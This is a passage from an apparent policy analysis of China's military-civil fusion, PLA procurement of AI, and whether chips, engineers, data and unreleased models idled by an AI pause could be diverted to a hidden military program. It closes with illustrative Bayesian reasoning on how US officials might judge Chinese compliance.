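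Licensing requirements are part of the obstacle. A company needs a certificate to develop or make advanced weapons, and secrecy clearance for sensitive work. Only about 1,000 private firms held the certificate in 2016. Kania and Laskai reported that companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, could not get the necessary licenses. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, would have trouble doing the same. Officials could make exceptions for valuable companies but often seemed reluctant to.

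State firms are also part of the problem because they hold state-approved monopolies in much of the arms business. Personal ties and bribery gave senior officers reasons to keep buying from them even when a private company had something better. Xi attacked the corruption but, according to Kania and Laskai, largely gave up on reforming the state firms. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021), an article in *Asia Policy*, similarly suggests that the record of fusion may show how hard it is for China to bring market forces into its state sector.

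Many companies also saw little reason to seek military work. The civilian market often paid better, and a known link to the PLA could drive away customers abroad. More than 35 investment funds for military-civil fusion had appeared since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. But some apparently never raised or spent what they announced, and some of the money may have gone back to the state arms makers.

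The 2 percent figure is weaker evidence than skeptics sometimes suggest, because an army needs only the technology companies that have something it wants, and a single model from DeepSeek can serve thousands of units. The figure is also old. But in 2025 McFaul and colleagues still found that private vendors faced high barriers to entry and that state firms were shielded from competition, above all in major weapons.

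### Improvement and compulsion

Kania later put more weight on what fusion might achieve. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) called fusion "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy and thought it could have a particular effect in new fields such as AI. This is mostly a change of emphasis, since the 2021 brief had already warned against dismissing China's long-term potential.

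People who think fusion is improving can point to military purchases. McFaul and Bresnick have seen documents in which the PLA requests DJI drones, Unitree robotic dogs and iFlytek algorithms, and they conclude that the military increasingly relies on civilian technology. These requests show demand, but not all of them are evidence of fusion. Armies on both sides of the war in Ukraine have flown DJI drones without DJI's cooperation. A contract for DJI's engineers to design a drone to PLA specifications would be much better evidence.

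Other people argue that none of this matters because the party can compel a company to help. Kania and Laskai found no law that requires companies to do so, although American politicians have often claimed there is one. Mike Pence, then vice president, said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". The investor Peter Thiel had pointed to a constitutional amendment, but Kania and Laskai think he meant a 2017 change to the party's own constitution, which lists fusion among several strategies and places no requirements on companies. The legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and had a draft by 2018, but had made little progress by 2020.

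They accept that the party can get something it badly wants without a law. But they argue that coercion cannot make a whole system work, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and companies can stall. When regulators demanded user data from Didi, a ride-hailing company, it handed over printouts instead of digital files. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for its credit-scoring program.

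The stalling happened in a more relaxed period, before regulators fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion and Didi about $1.2 billion, and executives are presumably more careful now. The argument about complex weapons also applies poorly to AI models, because a finished model is a set of files that one engineer can copy in an afternoon. If the army ordered a company to hand one over, it would need very little cooperation. Coercion would work less well if the army wanted the company's researchers to build the next model, because it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher is trying.

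US officials tend to assume that China's big companies already help the military. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it cited indirect links to the state assets commission and contributions to fusion through projects with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Projects with that ministry need not involve the PLA, so the listing is weak evidence that Alibaba has given the PLA anything, though it is a good guide to how the Pentagon defines a military company.

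### The 100 Trust case

Both sides can cite Shanxi 100 Trust, the server company that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) describes a 266-person firm in Taiyuan, the capital of a coal-mining province. The company has clearance for classified projects and significant contracts with a state aerospace group, and it says Xi has reviewed its products three times. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the company did not answer questions about its relationship with Huawei or the PLA.

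On February 8, 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified materials in a bid. It banned the company, its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid from all military procurement for one year.

Sun attributes the company's rise to two conditions. First, American export controls have made Nvidia chips hard to get, so firms like 100 Trust depend on Huawei hardware and the state's favor, and winning military work is a way to show loyalty. Second, DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so any bidder can offer the same one. The advantage goes to whoever can install it fastest, and small private firms are usually quicker than state conglomerates.

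An optimist about fusion would say the reforms worked as intended. A small company far from the usual technology centers got its clearances and won major contracts against much larger rivals. When it cheated, the PLA noticed and punished it publicly. A skeptic would reply that one of the PLA's best-connected private AI suppliers lied to get work, and would wonder how many others did so without getting caught. Sun calls such violations "common enough" but gives no rate.

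Sun does not say what 100 Trust falsified. A forged certificate or false sales record would be ordinary fraud, but if the company lied about how well its AI systems perform, the PLA might own several that don't work as promised.

Private firms seem to do much of the quick, inexpensive work of installing and adapting commercial AI, while state firms and institutes keep the larger projects. Sun goes too far in saying that private firms are "doing most of the delivering". They won most of the DeepSeek contracts that the Jamestown Foundation examined, and most of the repeat winners in CSET's data report no state ownership. But winning a contract does not show that a firm delivered the work, and state enterprises won more than twice as much money as private vendors in the CSET data.

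### Blacklists and purges

According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the PLA has a private warning list for early concerns about suppliers, a suspension list for limited violations and a public blacklist for serious ones. Like 100 Trust, the network security company Beijing TopSec got into trouble. It received a three-year suspension from certain services in 2024 over alleged collusion on an army bid. In January 2026, after a two-year investigation, the authorities banned it from military procurement for life.

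NTD's *China's Military Blacklists Elite Defense Universities* reports that the PLA's Central Theater Command permanently barred the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the top fifteen suppliers in CSET's data, and suspended two other members of the Seven Sons for three years. NTD is strongly hostile to the Communist Party, so the report needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, the PLA has problems with established institutions as well as inexperienced private bidders.

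The purge at the top is much better documented. The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026) calls the campaign, which began in mid-2023, the country's biggest military purge in half a century. In September 2026 the party expelled Zhang Youxia, its highest-ranking general, and Liu Zhenli, another top officer, over alleged corruption and disloyalty, according to the Associated Press' *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026). CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) reports that state media said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money". Zhang had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's weapons.

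Corruption cases have also reached the civilian side of the arms business. In August a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the defense industry regulator, to ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan (about $8 million) in bribes between 2008 and 2025, according to AsiaOne's *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). The regulator helps decide which companies may make weapons. In June, investigators opened a case against another senior defense industry official, Bian Zhigang, according to *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown* (Zhang, 2026).

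The purge could help or hurt fusion. Bribery and old friendships kept private companies out, so removing corrupt officers ought to help them. Sun thinks it may already have done so, because the purge broke up the relationships that traditional suppliers relied on, while companies that compete on speed lost less. But Sun also describes the machinery of approval and oversight as "hollowed out", and contracts still need approval. A frightened procurement officer might well choose a state arms group over an unknown startup, because buying from the usual supplier is unlikely to raise questions.

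The purge did not stop the PLA from ordering AI. Published awards rose in 2024, and according to Sun, the DeepSeek notices became more frequent throughout 2025, while the purge deepened. The purge may have delayed delivery and testing, but the notices do not record either.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

Some of the missing research could be done without new access to secret information. CSET could classify the 1,222 organizations that won one contract each, and the losing bidders whose names it has, then compare private and state shares for each year to see whether the private share is growing. Separating language models from drones and virtual reality equipment, which a pause would affect much less, would also help.

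Delivery matters more than contract awards. Sun suggests watching for repeat awards, recruitment for defense work and verified records of technical delivery. A repeat order from the same unit is a useful sign because a unit that had received a useless system would probably buy from another supplier. Civilian sources can also help. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) calls data from China's civilian drone industry and research institutes "a treasure trove" for understanding the future of the country's military technology.

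The ban on 100 Trust is a small natural experiment in how easily the PLA can replace a company that installs AI models. If PLA units quickly hired other companies to do the same kind of work with the same models, the PLA can replace an installer without much trouble. A long gap in its DeepSeek projects would suggest that few suppliers have both the skills and the clearances. Neither result would show how well the PLA could replace DeepSeek itself.

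To judge how well military-civil fusion works in practice, researchers would need to know what passes directly between the PLA and the frontier laboratories, such as unpublished models, engineers on loan or time on company chips. The closest public evidence is the House committees' report of military visits to Zhipu. Contracts for such exchanges would probably be classified, so foreign intelligence agencies may already know more than has been published.

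Public evidence may also become scarcer. Beijing has restricted foreign access to company registration databases, court records and academic archives, and Sun expects that it could restrict access to military procurement data too. CSET used company registrations to identify the PLA's suppliers, so its study may already be harder to repeat for 2025 and 2026 than it was to conduct for the first two years.

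## Whether paused chips, staff and models could move into classified work

A pause on large training runs would leave China's AI companies with chips, engineers, data and half-finished models that they could no longer use as planned. A classified program could use all of them, so a pause meant to slow AI might speed up military AI. The army would need only a small part of China's chips to train a model larger than Kimi K2, but it would have more trouble getting a team that knew how to do it.

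### When the state may take what it needs

The National Defense Mobilization Law is the main legal basis for taking civilian property. Legislators revised it in August 2026, and the revision took effect on October 1. The official text, in 党建网's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), allows mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" are threatened. Normally the legislature's Standing Committee decides and the president issues the order. Under Article 14, if a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission may act first and report to the committee at the same time.

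A pause on AI is not a threat of this kind, so Beijing would need some other reason to mobilize. "Development interests" is a loose term, and the government could claim that American chip controls endanger them. But a mobilization order during a voluntary pause would alarm Washington and undo any goodwill the pause had created. Emergency measures under Article 14 might attract less attention, since they need no presidential order.

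The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) argues that Beijing could probably invoke the revised law without being at war. It also argues that the law shifts from "requisitioning" property to "expropriating" it, which would imply more permanent control. This shift is smaller than it sounds because the revised law's chapter on civilian resources covers both, and the National Defense Law already allowed the state to "expropriate or requisition" equipment and facilities for mobilization, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020).

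The April 2026 draft of the revision, which NPC Observer hosts, describes the procedure in more detail. A PLA unit that wants civilian property must apply to a civilian government at county level or above. The government may requisition the property only after the state has decided to mobilize, and only if official reserves cannot meet the need in time. It registers what it takes, gives the owner a receipt, and later returns the property or pays compensation. The draft leaves requisitions for military exercises to separate rules, but training a language model for months is unlikely to count as one.

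Samantha Hoffman draws a stronger conclusion from the draft in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*. Hoffman writes that the legal system treats models such as Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset" and that companies have continuing duties to prepare. This is right about planning, but a duty to prepare does not require a company to hand over a model in peacetime. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish state research institute, is more balanced. It finds that the draft would not revolutionize the mobilization system but would considerably increase China's ability to mobilize technology and digital resources quickly.

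The National Intelligence Law of 2017 matters more in peacetime because it requires no mobilization. It imposes a general duty to support intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies, including the PLA's own intelligence bodies and the two security ministries, demand help from organizations and citizens. Article 17 allows their staff to requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, which they must later return. Article 17 does not mention servers or software. An agency could argue that a data center is a building, or that running a training job is "assistance", and the company would probably not challenge this in court.

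In most cases, the army could rent the chips, hire the engineers and license the model without having to seize anything. A company that had just lost its main line of work might welcome the business. All of this would be lawful if the pause order did not cover military contracts.

### How many chips China has

In June 2025 the industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops, the latest official figure that allows a simple calculation. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ calculations per second, so this equals about 788,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The figure probably includes many old and poorly connected chips. It is also well over a year old, and the stock has certainly grown since.

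As a rough check, supply estimates add up to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, not counting chips Chinese companies bought before 2024. Analysts thought Nvidia sold about a million H20s to China in 2024. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export rules, and a million of them have the raw speed of about 150,000 H100s. The Center for a New American Security's middle estimate for smuggling that year was 140,000 chips, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An American export-control official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, equal to about 160,000 H100s if all were its 910C model. Outside analysts expected Huawei to make more.

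Supply in 2026 is harder to add up. McFaul and Bresnick mention in their article on American compute that the Trump administration opened a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. This doesn't show how many chips were delivered, and Washington moved to tighten the rules again in November. Within China, Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for chip controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. The figures also compare yearly production, not the chips each country already has.

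Most of the Chinese chips that outsiders can trace belong to companies. ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia. The three big telecom operators, all state-owned, together reported more than 100 exaflops of AI computing in mid-2025. An order addressed to AI developers might not affect these operators' data centers, which serve many customers. State laboratories have much less computing power. Peng Cheng Laboratory's Cloud Brain II, built from 4,096 Huawei chips in 2020, has a peak speed of about one exaflop. At 40 percent of that speed, a training run the size of Kimi K2's would take about three months.

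Nobody seems to have published a credible estimate of the PLA's share. McFaul and Bresnick have seen hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware, but they write that they can't use their documents to assess the scale of its use.

More is known about military supercomputers built for simulation. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which the PLA runs, had used one to study hypersonic flight. That year, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to four of China's national supercomputing centers and three chip designers, partly because of their support for the military. China has stopped submitting its newest machines to the international ranking of supercomputers, so their full size is uncertain. Such machines have some use for AI. In 2022, Chinese researchers reported training a very large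 language model on a new Sunway supercomputer at more than one exaflop, but this took a great deal of special programming. Using a military supercomputer for AI would also take time away from missile simulations.

### A diverted training run

Suppose the state moved 20,000 chips of the H100's class to a classified program and ran them for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. They would perform

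20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ calculations.

The diverted run would be about 21 times as large as the main training run of Kimi K2. Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, uses 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the diverted run would be nine times as large. Newer models such as Kimi K3 probably took more computation, but even if K3 took ten times as much as K2, the diverted run would be twice as large as K3's.

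The 20,000 chips would represent only 2.5 percent of the official stock of June 2025, or about 4.5 percent of the smaller total from supply estimates. Weaker chips would also be enough for a substantial run:

| 20,000 chips for 90 days | Peak speed per chip | Share of peak achieved | Total calculations | Multiple of Kimi K2 | Share of official 2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 class | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 6 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 2.5% |
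| Huawei 910C class | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 4 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 2.0% |
| Huawei 910B class | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 30% | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 0.8% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 0.4% |

Huawei reported the 30 percent figure for its chips in 2025, based on training a large model on about 6,000 of them. A program that had only the weaker 910B could match the H100 run with about 89,000 chips, or 3.4 percent of the official stock, but making them all work together would be much harder.

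By this calculation, the army could match the scale of recent Chinese models, but not necessarily keep up with the United States. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. To match that in 90 days, the program would need around 160,000 H100-class chips, a fifth of the official stock. If China paused alone, a program using 20,000 diverted chips would probably keep falling further behind the best American models. Under a joint pause, the same program could be much more valuable because American companies would have stopped too.

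Developing a model also takes more than a final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final runs of the models it released. If a military team needed four times as much computing for experiments as for the final run, the same 20,000 chips would be busy for 15 months. Experienced engineers from the companies could shorten this considerably, since they would already know many of the experiments' results.

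### Whether the chips would be free

A pause might not leave chips idle. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories call the shortage of compute a chief constraint on their progress. A company that could not train its next model would therefore have good reason to use its chips to serve customers instead. Only a limit on total compute would force it to turn many of them off. Under the other kinds of pause, the army would have to outbid or displace commercial users to get chips.

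But the army may not need a pause to find ordinary spare computing capacity. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of China's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had built data centers in a hurry, often without the equipment or staff for large training runs. Some of those sites have presumably found customers since.

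A large training run needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, and most of the suitable clusters belong to the companies that a pause would affect. The simplest way to divert one would be to leave it in place and change who uses it. The military would then have to secure the site, replace staff who lack clearance and cut the machines off from the company's other networks. It might prefer to move the hardware to a base, which would require new power and cooling there. Twenty thousand H100-class chips and their supporting equipment need around 30 megawatts.

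The law is little obstacle if Beijing has mobilized. The draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which plainly includes chips and data centers. The state could also find these easily. The revised law requires recipients of official surveys of mobilization potential to supply information, a duty that China Military Online, the PLA's news website, describes as new. *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, by Richter and Rosen, describes information systems the state has built to track what it could mobilize.

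Mobilizing resources is still harder than listing them. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology who found that China's huge drone industry could meet just 60 percent of wartime needs. A Beijing defense think tank blamed the shortfall mostly on the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. It wrote that resources nobody can quickly identify and organize are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". Chips should be easier to identify and organize than drones, because a few companies keep large numbers of them in a few places.

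Foreigners would probably notice chips being moved to a military base more easily than the army taking over chips in a civilian data center. The data center's heat would look the same from a satellite whether DeepSeek or the army was training a model inside. Commercial customers might complain that they could no longer rent capacity. A listed company such as Alibaba would have to account for the chips in its financial reports, but it could record a secret military contract as ordinary cloud revenue from a government customer.

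### The engineers

The people who train frontier models are harder to move than the chips. In the April draft, the state may call on citizens for "national defense service", which includes supporting military operations, after it has mobilized. This usually applies to men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, but the age limits do not apply to specialists with particular skills. Employers keep paying staff who are called up. Some organizations must also form specialist teams and train them in peacetime. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a brief from a company that sells data on Chinese firms, lists telecommunications, cybersecurity and defense research among the sectors with the duty to form these teams under the final law, but not AI development as such.

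In peacetime the army would therefore have to recruit. It could offer money and housing, appeal to patriotism, and give engineers access to chips they could not use at their old jobs. That access might be quite persuasive during a pause, because researchers who went into AI to build the best models could find that only the military was still building them. Others would not want to give up publishing and foreign travel, or would fail a security check because they had spent years abroad.

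Drafting individuals would not be enough, because much of the skill belongs to a team that has worked together. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware. At the same rate, a run on 20,000 chips for 90 days would stop about 850 times. Engineers who have been through this know how to restart quickly and tell a broken chip from a coding error. Even experienced engineers have had trouble with Huawei hardware. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips in 2025, despite having Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training. The problem may be easing, since McFaul and Bresnick note reports that Zhipu now trains on Huawei chips.

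The shortage of people could also matter less over time. Anthropic expects AI models to do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. A small military team with a strong coding model might then do work that once took a hundred engineers, though it would still need a few people who could tell when the model was wrong.

If a whole team left for secret work, foreigners might notice that it had stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This method would work less well on Chinese AI during a pause, because researchers whose companies had stopped training would have less to publish anyway. Better clues would be changes of address, sudden limits on travel and the disappearance of particular specialists, such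 as those who run very large clusters. But an engineer who stayed at DeepSeek and did military work three days a week would leave almost no clues.

### Data and unreleased models

Companies' training text would be easy to copy. At around four bytes per token, the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2 would take up about 60 terabytes, which fits on three or four large hard drives. A company could give the army a copy and keep its own. This would save the army the months that engineers spend collecting text and removing duplicates and low-quality text. The army would still have to supply its own military data.

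Article 7 of the revised mobilization law sets up a system to lawfully collect and use data "closely related" to mobilization. The article does not list the data it covers or give the PLA a right to search any company's servers, and the word "lawfully" leaves the privacy and data laws in place. Datenna therefore goes too far in concluding that no meaningful legal barrier remains between Chinese companies' data and the military. A company might reasonably argue that a general collection of web pages is not closely related to defense, but it is unclear how long the company would maintain that argument against an official request.

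Unreleased models may be the greatest gain for a classified program, because the companies have already done the computing and engineering. If a pause banned release but not training, companies would keep accumulating unreleased models. A ban on training would interrupt some runs partway through. If a run the size of Kimi K2's was 80 percent complete when it was stopped, a team with 1,000 H100-class chips could finish it in about 17 days, provided it had the company's code and the saved state of the training process as well as the model itself.

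The draft law treats models less clearly than chips. Its definition of civilian resources covers physical things, and a model's parameters are hard to call "materials". Software and data appear in the articles on military research and production. Organizations with assigned tasks must keep reserves of them in peacetime, and after mobilization their suppliers must put those tasks first. This resembles a priority order more than a seizure. In peacetime, an intelligence agency could ask for a copy of a model under its power to demand assistance, or buy one.

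A company might resist giving the military its best unreleased model, because that model would be its main advantage when the pause ends and a leak from a military office could give that advantage to a rival. But the company would have few technical ways to resist, and outsiders would have almost no chance of seeing the transfer, since it would involve no shipment or new building. A foreign intelligence service might learn of it from an inside source, or much later from a military system that performed better than any public model could explain.

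### The missing military model

The main evidence that the army has not trained a frontier model is that its known requests for chips are small. A cluster of 20,000 chips would be more than a thousand times as large as the one its laboratory requested in May 2025. McFaul and Bresnick mention hundreds of requests. Even if there were 900, for sixteen chips each, they would total only 14,400 chips, spread over many units that could not train one model together. Most of the requests were for hardware to be installed on the units' own premises.

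The largest cloud request shows how hard such documents are to interpret. In July 2024, a PLA unit sought 10 million core hours. That would occupy about 1,140 processor cores for a year, or perhaps twenty ordinary servers. If the unit meant hours on whole A100 chips, the same number would be enough to train Kimi K2 one and a half times. The first reading is much more likely, because a "core" normally means part of a processor. A foreign analyst who guessed wrong would misjudge the project's computing needs by a very large factor.

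No public source shows that the PLA has trained a frontier model from scratch. In 2024, researchers connected to the Academy of Military Sciences described ChatBIT, the best-known Chinese military language model, which they made by adapting a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta. Their use of Meta's model, like the requests for DeepSeek, suggests that they had nothing better in-house.

How much the absence proves depends on how likely a secret program would be to show itself. Suppose an analyst began with a 10 percent belief that such a model existed and thought there was a 70 percent chance that it would have left no public trace. Finding no trace should then lower the belief to

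(0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the small change is realistic for a program that would buy its chips quietly and publish nothing. The lack of any public trace is better evidence against a large program that has run for years, with thousands of staff and several data centers, because somebody would probably have talked or left a purchase record. It is weak evidence against a single cluster that a state company runs for a few dozen researchers.

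All the evidence also dates from a period when PLA units could download excellent models for free. Training a frontier model would have been expensive, and the result only slightly different. A long pause would give the army more reason to train its own, and it could start a program it had never needed before. Its past requests for sixteen chips would then be a poor guide to what it would request next, or to whether it would do so publicly.

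## How a rival would judge a pause that may exclude classified programs

If China paused its AI companies, American officials would see much the same thing whether or not the PLA was secretly training a model. They would have to estimate the chance of a hidden program from indirect clues and decide whether to slow American AI in return. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this an "assurance dilemma", in which two rivals may both gain from an agreement but neither can be sure the other will keep it.

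### What a quiet year would prove

An example with invented numbers shows how little a pause might change an analyst's mind. Suppose an American analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that China would keep a hidden program going. The analyst believes that Chinese leaders who meant to restrain everyone would announce a pause with probability 0.9. Leaders who meant to keep a hidden program would do so with probability 0.6, because they would fear exposure. Once Beijing announces the pause, the analyst's estimate falls to

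(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40 percent.

American intelligence then searches for a year and finds no sign of a program. If there is no program, the chance of this is 0.95, since a search occasionally raises a false alarm. If there is one, the chance is still 0.8, because a program inside an ordinary data center is hard to spot. The estimate falls only to

(0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 36 percent.

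The search achieves so little because it would miss four hidden programs in five. Even if each year's search were independent of the last, it would take six quiet years to bring the estimate below 20 percent. It would actually take longer, since a program that escaped notice in its first year would probably escape in its second for the same reasons. If American intelligence instead had a 64 percent chance of finding a hidden program, one quiet year would bring the estimate from 40 to 20 percent.

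The result also depends heavily on what the analyst believed beforehand:

| Estimate before the pause | After the announcement | After a year without signs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 73% | 69% |

Two analysts who disagreed about China before the pause would therefore still disagree a year later, even if they had read the same intelligence and reasoned correctly from it.

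The announcement could even raise the analyst's estimate that China has a hidden program. A government gives up less by pausing if its army can ignore the pause, so leaders with a hidden program might be more willing to announce a pause. If the analyst swapped the two probabilities, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60 percent. The original probabilities fit a pause that Chinese leaders ordered because they feared the technology, while the swapped ones fit a pause they accepted as part of a bargain. An American analyst would need to know why China had paused to judge what the pause implied about the PLA.

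### When to slow down in return

Suppose the United States would gain an amount *g* if both countries held back, and lose an amount *l* if it slowed down while a hidden Chinese program continued. Both are measured against carrying on at full speed. If *p* is the chance of a hidden program, slowing down is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*, which means *p* < *g* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

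If the loss is four times the gain, the United States should reciprocate only when it puts the chance that China is deceiving it below 20 percent. The analyst's estimate of 36 percent is well above that limit. If the loss and the gain are equal, the limit is 50 percent, and the United States should slow down despite a 36 percent chance of deception.

The size of the possible military gain therefore matters as much as its likelihood. Halving the harm that a hidden program could do reduces the expected loss as much as halving the chance that the program exists. If a government sees a 60 percent chance of a program that could cost it half of *g*, it should accept the pause even though it thinks China is probably violating it, because the limit is 67 percent. If it sees a 10 percent chance of a program that could cost it twelve times *g*, it should refuse even though it thinks China is probably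 complying, because the limit is about 8 percent.

Inspections lower the probability of cheating, while export controls on chips limit the loss from it, because a PLA with access to fewer chips could do less with a hidden program. This helps explain why Amodei proposed a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay, a combination that Beijing took as proof of bad faith. Americans would ask for the same controls whether they wanted a margin of safety against cheating or wanted to hold China back.

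The rule treats reciprocating as all or nothing, but Washington could slow its companies and leave its own classified work alone. That would reduce the loss from Chinese cheating, but it would also give Beijing the same doubt about the Pentagon. The rule also assumes that the United States would prefer mutual restraint to racing ahead while China's companies paused. If it would rather race ahead, *g* is negative and no amount of trust would persuade it to slow down.

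How much certainty to demand is a political choice as well as a technical one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, discusses it under political options, along with which activities to verify.

### What a hidden program could gain

Americans disagree considerably about the size of the loss. In its paper on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that when a model reaches a new military capability, the regime that controls the model can field that capability "in weeks, not years". This is plausible for hacking, where operators mainly need to run the model, but less so for drones, since the PLA usually allows three to six months for a prototype alone in its own requests. Anthropic also expects advanced models to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. A hidden program could therefore help the PLA in ways that would not show up in weapons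 for years.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in models would give China military dominance. Wars also depend on manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances, which a better model does not supply. This objection is strongest for a conventional war lasting months or years and weaker for hacking, where a lead of a few months could be enough to break into systems that stay compromised afterwards.

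In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) tries to reduce the loss by limiting the slowdown. He explains that pacing does not mean halting training, and suggests that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes his view that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes. Beyond that point, he argues, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects" would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The phrase covers Chinese Communist Party (CCP) projects generally, so a pause that stopped DeepSeek but not the PLA would leave some of them unpaced.

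Suppose the American lead is seven months, the average Epoch AI has estimated, and a hidden program improves as fast as China's companies do now. If American developers stopped completely, the program would catch up in seven months. If they worked at half speed, it would need 14. If the program also ran at half speed, because it had fewer chips and engineers than the companies, it would not catch up. Washington could therefore slow down somewhat without knowing whether a hidden program existed, as long as it knew how large its lead was.

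A Chinese pause would make the American lead harder to measure, because American researchers estimate it mostly by testing models that Chinese companies release. During a pause, there might be no new models to test, and a hidden program would not publish its own. American officials would therefore be least sure of their lead late in a long pause, when it would also be smallest.

### How Americans have judged Chinese restraint

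Most American officials have not had to consider whether a Chinese pause would cover the PLA, because they do not expect China to pause at all. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. The report notes that Chinese cooperation might change Bessent's mind, or it might turn out that the United States did not want a pause anyway. Trump's position offers little support for the first possibility. In early October, days after the Washington summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, as reported in The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

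Congress has mostly tried to limit what China can do, which does not require judging its intentions. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips in foreign data centers, though by May the Senate had not passed the bill, according to Anthropic. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who had joined Anthropic, urged the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". For someone with that aim, a Chinese civilian pause would be an opportunity, because the United States could widen its lead over China's companies by carrying on. The possibility of a hidden military program would be another reason to do so.

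The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank known for its work on nuclear weapons, is more suspicious still. It argues that China is behind in foundation models and advanced chips, and therefore gains by slowing everyone else while it speeds up. It also argues against treating AI like weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over inputs such as chips and talent. On this view, Washington should expect any Chinese offer of restraint to be tactical. But the argument is less convincing if China's own companies stopped first, since China would be giving up the chance to catch up in civilian AI. It would be more convincing if the PLA kept a large program, but outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether it would.

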